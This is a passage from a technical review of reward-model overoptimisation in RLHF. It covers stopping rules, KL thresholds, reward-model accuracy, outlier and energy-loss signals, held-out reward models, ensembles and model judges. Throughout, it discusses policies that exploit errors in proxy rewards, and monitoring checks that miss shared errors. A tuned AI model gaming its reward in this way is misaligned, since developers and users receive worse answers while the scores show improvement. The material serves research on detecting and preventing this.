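In the first case above, the proxy score is still rising at about 90% of its maximum rate when quality peaks. It levels off only when β is around 0.2, where the policy gives the bad answer more than 99% of the time, so stopping at the plateau would be too late. Stopping at a plateau can also be too early, as Ackermann and colleagues found in their runs with reference resets.

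Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, tested a similar rule on the training loss. They wanted to free computers on a shared cluster by stopping RLHF runs that had passed their peak. Their plateau rule stopped a run when its loss had improved by less than 2% over three checkpoints. It caught 38.3% of the runs that went bad, but also stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones.

Of the runs the rule stopped, 57.0% were bad. Bad runs made up 57.1% of all RLHF runs, so stopping RLHF runs at random would have been just as accurate. The healthy group apparently includes other kinds of fine-tuning, because a rule that stopped every RLHF run stopped only 64.5% of that group.

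However, a simulator generated the loss and quality curves for all of these runs from formulas. Quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through the bad runs and then fell, while in the healthy runs it kept rising. The simulator drew the point where the loss levelled off from the same range for both, so the loss could not have distinguished them. The result follows from that design choice and is therefore weak evidence about how informative the loss is in real training.

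Zhang and colleagues recommend stopping a run after two consecutive falls in its score on a separate benchmark. This method caught 99.3% of the bad runs and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. When they added much more noise to the benchmark scores, those figures worsened to 69.6% and 14.0%. The method measures quality directly, so it needs a benchmark that people trust for the task. When scores were checked after every 15% of training, a rule that required four consecutive falls stopped almost no runs, because too few checks remained after the peak. The researchers say the main test still missing is one on records from real training runs.

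### KL thresholds

A KL threshold stops training once the policy reaches a set distance from the reference. That distance limits how much harm tuning can have done. If the true quality of every answer to a prompt lies within a range of R points, average quality cannot have fallen by more than R√(KL/2). This limit is a fifth of the range at 0.08 nats, but by 2 nats it is the whole range and no longer rules out any decline. The summarisation policies that labellers preferred to human-written summaries were far past that point, at 14 to 18 nats from their references.

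At larger distances, a threshold has to come from a curve measured in an earlier run, and the best threshold varies widely. Selecting summaries by ROUGE reduced human preference within 6.6 nats, while some simulated policies kept a positive gold score up to about 200 nats. The log M budget rule would set the threshold from the number of comparisons, but its tests did not involve tuning a policy.

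### The reward model's accuracy

Before tuning begins, developers usually check how often the reward model agrees with people on pairs of answers held out of its training. This accuracy can help locate the peak only if reward models with the same accuracy have their peaks in about the same place.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of tuning on it. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. Each reward model served as the gold model for the other nine, giving 90 pairs of proxy and gold models. For each pair, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, using the gold model's preferences as the correct answers. They also divided the gain in gold score from tuning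 on the proxy by the gain from tuning on the gold model itself.

Proxies with higher accuracy generally produced better policies. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-1,280, which is about 6.2 nats from the reference, and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. But proxies with similar accuracy sometimes gave very different results, and the correlation was much lower when the reward models differed in the amount of training data rather than in architecture and size.

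A further experiment varied the KL penalty in PPO. The last column of the table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the policy tuned on the most accurate proxy. This value would be 1 if that policy always came first and 0.5 if it always came second.

| β | Rank correlation of accuracy with results | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
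| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

Wen and colleagues think a moderate penalty keeps training more stable and closer to the reference, which makes its results easier to predict. The penalty also limits how much any policy can gain, so the best reward model is less likely to produce the best policy. The evidence for the first effect is weak, because the correlation without a penalty was 0.61 in their main experiment and 0.48 here, a difference of more than half the range in the table.

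Their theory shows what accuracy would reveal if the reward model's errors were simple. Suppose that the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Each point of proxy score gained in tuning then brings a fixed amount g of true quality. The researchers calculated the relationship between g and accuracy numerically, but it also has an exact formula:

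accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√g)/π.

An accuracy of 70% gives a g of 0.35, 75% gives 0.50 and 80% gives 0.65. Under these assumptions, a more accurate reward model improves the policy faster. But the assumptions that make accuracy so informative also rule out overoptimisation, so quality never peaks at any of these accuracies.

The best-of-n results did not consistently follow this theory. Gold scores hardly fell as n grew when one reward model was the gold standard, but with another they fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as proxies in the first group. A proxy's accuracy therefore did not predict whether gold scores would decline or where the decline would start.

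The three-answer example shows how a large error can have almost no effect on accuracy. If the test pairs come from the reference policy and each contains two different answers, only 1.1% of them include the third answer. The reward model ranks 98.9% of the pairs correctly if that answer's true value is −3, and all of them if it is +3. Noise in human labels could easily hide that difference.

Changing the test pairs can help somewhat. For PPO, Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted results better when the preferred answer was among the best available and the rejected one was of middling quality. Tuning moves the policy toward high-scoring answers, so errors in scoring those answers matter most. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation only from 0.64 to 0.67, and gave no significant advantage when the labelling budget was fixed.

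### Outliers inside the reward model

Other researchers have looked for signs of overoptimisation in the models' internal activations. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, designed a reward model called InfoRM to ignore features of an answer that are irrelevant to people's preferences, such as length. InfoRM compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, called its latent representation, and calculates the score from that. Its training rewards correct predictions of people's choices and penalises any other information that the representation keeps about the answer. They found that overoptimised answers were outliers in this latent representation.

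To detect unusual answers, they first compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the latent representations of the supervised model's answers. They then measure how far the representation s of each new answer is from that mean:

D(s) = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) ).

The Mahalanobis distance, D, measures how far an answer is from the supervised model's answers, and counts a deviation as larger in directions where those answers vary little. If those answers are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance at least that large. The method flags answers for which this probability is below 1%, and tracks the share of flagged answers during training.

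With an ordinary reward model, that share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to identify answers with known signs of overoptimisation, such as excessive caution, repetition or straying from the question. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, these answers had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the tuned models' other answers. The method depends on InfoRM's compressed representation. In an ordinary reward model, many outliers were answers that GPT-4 had not flagged.

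One proposal is to use the share of outliers to choose settings and to stop training early. This assumes that unusual answers are usually bad. In the three-answer example, the reward model represents the third answer identically whether it is worth −3 or +3, so the method would flag it in both cases or in neither. The method could also miss common errors. If the supervised model already agrees with users' mistaken beliefs half the time, a policy that always agrees may produce no outliers at all.

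GPT-4 looked only for bad behaviour that researchers already knew about, so its labels do not show whether the method would detect a new kind of error. The method also probably flags more than the nominal 1% of the supervised model's own answers, because the researchers first discard that model's most extreme answers to make the rest closer to a normal distribution. This reduces the estimated spread.

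### Energy loss in the policy's final layer

The same group also looked for a signal in the policy itself. Each layer of a language model takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a layer's energy loss as the sum of the absolute values of its inputs minus the sum of the absolute values of its outputs, averaged over the tokens of an answer.

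"The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF" reports that energy loss in the final layer, meaning the size of the layer's input minus the size of its output, rose gradually during PPO training in several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It rose further for answers that GPT-4 labelled as overoptimised than for the tuned models' other answers. People agreed with more than 95% of GPT-4's labels. Most of the rise came from a fall in the size of the output.

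The researchers argue that high energy loss makes answers less relevant to the prompt. They measure relevance by I, the mutual information between prompts and answers, and prove that

I ≤ E[(ΔE + α)²]/(2σ²) + log √(2πσ²),

where ΔE is the energy loss on a prompt, σ is a constant and α is the average size of the layer's outputs minus the average size of its inputs. They conclude that when ΔE is below −α, raising it lowers the limit on relevance. Above −α the limit rises again, and they leave open what happens there.

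However, α as defined in the paper equals minus the average energy loss, so the expectation in the formula is the variance of energy loss across prompts. If energy loss rose equally on every prompt, the limit would stay the same, so the theorem does not explain why a general rise should be harmful. A second theorem in the paper supports the argument better, because it limits relevance by the size of the final layer's outputs, which falls during training.

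Energy loss is hard to use in practice because it rises throughout training, including early on, when the answers are improving. The researchers link overoptimisation to an "excessive" rise, but their definition gives no threshold. To find one, a developer would have to measure quality in earlier runs and then assume that the same threshold applies to the new run.

Training can also penalise either internal signal instead of the KL distance. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on AlpacaFarm and GPT-4 as the judge, penalising changes in energy loss beat PPO with a KL penalty in 51% of comparisons and lost in 20%. In the same setup, penalising outliers in InfoRM beat InfoRM with a KL penalty in 50% of comparisons and lost in 11%. These results suggest that both signals are somewhat related to quality. But each penalty has its own strength, which the developer still has to tune.

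### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) studies a stopping rule that guarantees true reward never falls, provided the developer knows how far the true reward can differ from the proxy.

For a single prompt, the rule treats a policy as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the possible answers, and a reward as a direction in the same space. A change of policy raises the average reward if it is within 90° of that direction. Suppose we know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Any step within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction is then within 90° of the true reward's direction, so it cannot lower true quality. Training can continue safely until its next step would exceed that limit, which happens when the proxy score's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the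 largest possible gain per unit.

In tests on simulated environments with known true rewards, the rule prevented a decline in every case. The researchers had to approximate the path of steepest improvement, because the number of policies involved grows exponentially with the size of the environment. Using the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. Karwowski and colleagues found this loss somewhat surprising.

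The rule can sacrifice true quality because it must protect against every true reward within the angle θ of the proxy, including ones much worse than the actual one. In the three-answer example, the angle between the proxy and the true values is 11° if the third answer is worth +3. (This is after subtracting the average from each set of values, since adding a constant to every answer's value doesn't affect training.) If the developer knows that θ is at most 11°, the rule correctly allows β to fall indefinitely. If the developer can only say that θ is at most 35°, the rule forbids any move away from the reference policy, so true quality stays at 0.10 when it could have risen to almost 3.

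If the third answer is worth −3, the angle is 136°. Any limit on the angle that allows for this is above 90°, so no step is guaranteed to be safe and the policy has to stay where it is.

Estimating the angle from human ratings of the reference policy's answers can fail. The correlation between proxy score and true quality is also the cosine of an angle, but that angle weights each answer by how often the reference policy gives it. In the −3 case, the correlation is 0.87, or an angle of about 29°. If the developer used that as the limit, the rule would never stop training, and the policy would end up giving the bad answer every time.

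## Second reward models, ensembles and model judges in place of people

A rare, high-scoring answer looks the same in the training logs whether it is excellent or terrible. Scoring it with a second model could distinguish the two cases without new human ratings, but only if that model doesn't share the proxy reward model's error.

### A reward model from the other half of the data

A developer can use existing preference data to train a second reward model as a check on the first. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split their comparisons of a chat assistant's answers into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They tuned policies against one reward model and used the other only to score the results, much as a test set reveals overfitting. They set the KL penalty coefficient β to 0.001 and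 thought the penalty might be too weak to matter.

The two reward models' scores agreed closely for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the held-out model gave the policy lower scores than the model used for tuning did. Larger reward models were more robust.

When the proxy and held-out scores diverge, the policy has begun to exploit errors specific to one reward model, but its answers may still be improving. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that performance in these runs rose by both measures even as the gap opened. The point where the held-out score stops rising is a better estimate of when true quality peaks. The held-out score stops rising when its covariance with the proxy score, among the policy's current answers, reaches zero. If the held-out model's errors are uncorrelated with the proxy score, true quality also peaks at this point.

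Splitting the data helps with errors caused by luck, because an answer that won its only comparison by chance appears in one half, and the other reward model has no reason to overrate it. But both halves come from the same labellers following the same instructions, and Bai and colleagues warn of "correlated robustness failures". Their data contain likely causes of such failures. Crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. When testing the assistant with harmful requests, they picked the more harmful of two answers, so the data hardly showed what a thoughtful refusal looks like. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A reward model trained on the other half would have had the same gap in its data.

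The earlier three-answer example shows the effect of an error shared by two reward models. The bad answer has a true value of −3 and a proxy score of 4, an error of 7 points. Suppose a second reward model scores the dull and good answers correctly, at 0 and 1, but shares some or all of the error on the bad one.

| β | Proxy score | True quality | Second score, half the error shared | Second score, all of it shared |
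|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 0.88 | 1.18 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 2.45 | −0.37 | 0.74 | 1.86 |
| 0.2 | 3.99 | −2.98 | 0.50 | 3.99 |

With half the error shared, the second score still peaks, but at a β of 0.51 instead of 0.88. By that point true quality is −0.34, well below the reference policy's. If the models share at least four of the seven points of error, the second score never falls. Watching the gap between the scores would work even worse when the models share the whole error, because the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.59 as β falls to 0.5, then almost vanishes at 0.2, where the policy gives the bad answer nearly every time.

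Reward models that start from the same pretrained model can share errors, which a comparison between them would miss. To measure this effect, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. The resulting reward models had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test pairs. On Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models from different pretraining runs picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. When one reward model picked the answers, models from the same pretraining run rated its choices much more favourably than models from other runs did. Bai and colleagues' two reward models shared their pretraining data, so the gap between their scores may understate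 overoptimisation. A developer who wants a second reward model should therefore start it from a different pretrained model, though the two would still share the labellers' biases.

Splitting the data also makes the reward model less accurate. By Bai and colleagues' fitted formula for their helpfulness data, halving the number of comparisons lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. Retraining on all the data afterwards recovers that loss, but the new proxy may peak at a different point.

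Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare saved versions of a later policy. The crowdworkers' choices showed much smaller gains than the reward model had predicted. A significant part of the discrepancy arose because the prompts used for the predictions were conversations that other models had written, whereas in the human test the policies being compared had written the assistant's earlier turns. A second reward model applied to the original prompts would not have revealed this problem either.

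### Ensembles

With several reward models, a developer can also tune against all of them at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores r₁ to r_k from k reward models:

- mean: the average of the k scores
- worst case: the lowest of the k scores
- uncertainty-weighted: the average minus c times the variance of the scores, where c is a coefficient the developer chooses

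The example below has three reward models and sets c to 0.5.

| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Bad, and one model notices | 6, 4, −1 | 3.0 | −1.0 | −1.33 |
| Bad, and no model notices | 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

When only one reward model gives the bad answer a low score, the mean still ranks that answer above the good one, because the largest error outweighs the low score. The two conservative rules rank the good answer higher. None of the three rules helps when every model makes the same error.

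Coste and colleagues tested these rules on AlpacaFarm instructions with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each ensemble had five reward models, usually of 44 million parameters, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among labellers.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The conservative rules showed no overoptimisation, but taking the mean of the ensemble's rewards led to some when the labels were noisy.

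Overoptimisation was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a penalty with a β of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2 to stop it, and this lowered the gold score significantly. An ensemble can therefore change the best β by a large factor, so a value chosen for a single reward model should be retested before it is used with an ensemble.

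Ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well, and most reasonable values of c worked. But the conditions favoured ensembles, because labels were reversed at random, whereas a human bias, such as a preference for long answers, pushes every reward model in the same direction. The experiments also treated the gold model's scores as the truth, so its biases could not count as errors.

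Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less hopeful conclusion. Pairwise training doesn't determine where a reward model puts its zero for each prompt, so when several models' scores are combined, the lowest or median score may reflect only those arbitrary zero points. To fix this, they added a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

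One study compared ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-64 sampling on Reddit summaries, with 3-billion-parameter reward models and the members' scores averaged, ensembles with varied pretraining had a 90% win rate over the untuned model. The rate was 87.3% for ensembles with varied fine-tuning and averaged 85.3% for single reward models. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preference data, judged these comparisons. Under reinforcement learning, the judge's score sometimes fell while the training objective kept improving. This happened most with single reward models, often with ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning, and rarely with ensembles that varied the pretraining.

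Even the most diverse ensembles fail to prevent some errors. Assistants tuned for helpfulness wrote about half their answers as lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. Summaries tuned for factual accuracy became short and dropped their numbers. In each case, all the reward models in the ensemble favoured the change. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but far from the training data every member can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

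More recent designs mostly try to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes systems that do this by attaching several output layers to one shared model, varying only small adapter layers, or averaging the weights of several reward models. However, models built on one pretrained network have less of the diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

### Disagreement and the peak

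All of these methods use disagreement to change the reward, and the developer still has to choose a β for the new reward. There is little evidence on using disagreement to find the peak instead.

Reward models disagree more as tuning proceeds. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled summaries every 2,000 steps and found that pairs of reward models ranked them less and less alike, especially when the KL penalty was weak. When Coste and colleagues optimised against the mean score of five reward models, the variance among the models increased by a factor of 2.5 to 3. But neither project found a level of disagreement that marks the peak. Some growth is expected even while the answers are still improving, because better answers are also less like the training data.

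Including disagreement between reward models in the reward makes that disagreement a worse signal of overoptimisation. With noisy labels and the uncertainty-weighted rule, the variance between the reward models rose by only about 20%, even though that rule had not fully prevented overoptimisation without a KL penalty. The policy had learned to avoid answers on which the reward models disagreed, but it could still exploit errors they shared. A developer could restore some independence by keeping two of the five reward models out of the ensemble and using them only for monitoring, but all five could still share an error, such as favouring lists.

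### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model may make different errors from the reward model, because it didn't learn to judge answers from the project's preference data. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes two common formats, in which the judge either picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer. According to the paper, scores are likely to shift more than pairwise choices if the judge model changes. Pairwise choices are therefore safer for comparing values of β.

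Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the same policies with both their larger T5 reward model and PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more overoptimisation, with win rates that fell as the KL distance grew. This is direct evidence that a reward model trained on the same preferences can understate overoptimisation. People did not judge these policies, so the results don't show whether human win rates would have peaked at the same KL distance as PaLM 2's.

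A judge doesn't have to be accurate to find the peak, but its error rates have to stay the same as β changes. Suppose a judge picks the tuned answer 80% of the time when people prefer that answer, and 30% of the time when they prefer the reference policy's. If people prefer the tuned answer in a share p of comparisons, the judge reports a win rate of

0.8p + 0.3(1 − p).

This judge reports a 60% win rate for a policy that truly wins 60% of the time and 57.5% for one that truly wins 55%, so it ranks them correctly. But if the second policy writes longer answers, a bias towards length could lead the judge to pick them 45% of the time when people prefer the reference. The second policy's reported win rate would then be 64%, and the judge would rank the worse policy first. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's error rates into the estimate and allows them to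 differ between groups of outputs. For a sweep of β, that would mean measuring the judge's error rates for each policy.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that relying on a single judge skews results towards that model's own language and style. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested answers to open-ended business decisions, recommends human evaluation for such tasks after its one AI judge showed the behaviour described in earlier work. Adding judges from other companies may not help much, because, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the literature reports errors in the same direction across model families. Its own experiments used only one family, so they can't confirm this.

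How well model judges agree with people on optimised text depends heavily on what they are asked. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, people nearly always accepted GPT-4's labels of known faults, but finding a named fault is easier than deciding which of two fluent answers is better. The two model judges in Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment had to make that harder decision, and they agreed with each other about as often as expected by chance, so at least one of them must have predicted readers' preferences poorly.

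Model judges have been checked against people more directly in translation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) used GEMBA, a metric in which a language model scores each translation, to compare competition systems. The 95% confidence intervals from GEMBA alone were very narrow but contained the true difference in human scores only about 30% of the time. Scoring more text would narrow the intervals without removing the bias. The figure may be better or worse for a sweep of β, because these systems were not a series of policies tuned at different strengths.

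Independent judges are also getting harder to find. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that developers now use judges' verdicts as training rewards and to filter synthetic data. If a judge supplied the reward, its verdict on the tuned policy only repeats the proxy score. The AlpacaFarm experiments by Ackermann and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. One model both labelled the training comparisons and judged the final policies, so any bias it had towards certain answers would have counted as quality.

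### A few human ratings with many automatic scores

A developer can correct a biased automatic score with a small number of human ratings. The ratings measure the score's error, which the developer subtracts to get an unbiased estimate.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, did this with control variates, a standard method for reducing noise in simulations. Gao, Sicilia and Shi adapt a close relative, prediction-powered inference, to the comparison of two systems. Suppose two policies answer the same prompts. People rate both answers on L randomly chosen prompts, giving scores Y₁ and Y₂, and an automatic judge gives scores F₁ and F₂ on those prompts and on U others. The estimated difference in human score is

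w · mean over the U prompts of (F₁ − F₂) + mean over the L prompts of [(Y₁ − Y₂) − w(F₁ − F₂)].

The weight w sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. At w = 0 the estimate uses only the human ratings. For any fixed w the judge's bias cancels, because the estimate adds it once and subtracts it once.

Suppose policy 1 has a weaker KL penalty than policy 2, and the judge scores it 0.30 points higher on average across 4,000 prompts. On another 400 prompts, the judge scores policy 1 0.32 points higher, but people score it 0.05 lower. With w = 1, the estimated difference is 0.30 + (−0.05 − 0.32) = −0.07, so the developer should keep the stronger penalty, although the judge's scores alone would have wrongly favoured the weaker one.

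If U is much larger than L, the fraction of human ratings saved by using the best w equals the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. For example, a correlation of 0.6 saves 36% of the ratings. The sign of the correlation doesn't matter, so even a judge that tends to disagree with people can help.

The same algebra works for pairwise choices. If people and the judge each pick the two policies about equally often and agree on a share A of pairs, the correlation between their choices is 2A − 1. The summarisation labellers agreed with one another on 72% of the training pairs, and a judge that agreed with them as often would save 19% of the human work. Even a perfect judge, whose score gave the exact probability that a labeller would pick each answer, would save only 44%, because individual human choices are noisy.

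A model judge saves fewer human judgements on the comparisons that matter most in choosing β. On pairs written by the tuned summariser, labellers agreed only about 60% of the time. At that rate of agreement, a judge as good as another labeller reduces the number of human judgements needed by 4%, and even a perfect judge reduces it by 20%. The direct comparison that earlier needed 1,150 human judgements would still need about 920 with a perfect judge.

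Chaganty and colleagues found similarly modest gains in practice, between 7% and 13% on summaries and answers to questions. One reason was that automatic metrics such as ROUGE ranked whole systems well but individual answers poorly. For one system, the correlation between ROUGE and human judgement of single answers was only 0.31. The other reason was noise in the human judgements. Asking people to correct a summary and counting their edits cut the relative noise by about two thirds compared with asking for a rating. It also raised the price from about $0.15 to $0.40 per summary, and the number of edits may not measure the quality the developer wants.

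Modern metrics do better. On translation data from six WMT test sets, Gao, Sicilia and Shi found that the combined estimate detected real differences more often than human ratings alone. With GEMBA as the automatic score, its confidence intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone. Both policies should answer the same prompts, because using separate prompts raised the variance of the combined estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the test set. With few ratings, the usual test based on a normal distribution can produce too many false positives, so a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two policies' scores, is safer.

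A separate judge is a better choice for the automatic score than the proxy score. The proxy score could be used, since the method tolerates any bias, but near the peak it is almost uncorrelated with true quality within prompts, so it would save almost no ratings there.

The guarantee depends on people rating a random sample of the tuned policies' own outputs. In the three-answer example, the proxy score is 0.11 points too high on average for the reference policy. If a developer subtracted that error from every policy's proxy score, the estimate at a β of 0.5 would be 2.34, but true quality is −0.37. Rating outputs from the policy at 0.5 would quickly expose the mistake, because 32% of them are the bad answer. Each candidate β needs its own ratings because the proxy's average error changes with β.
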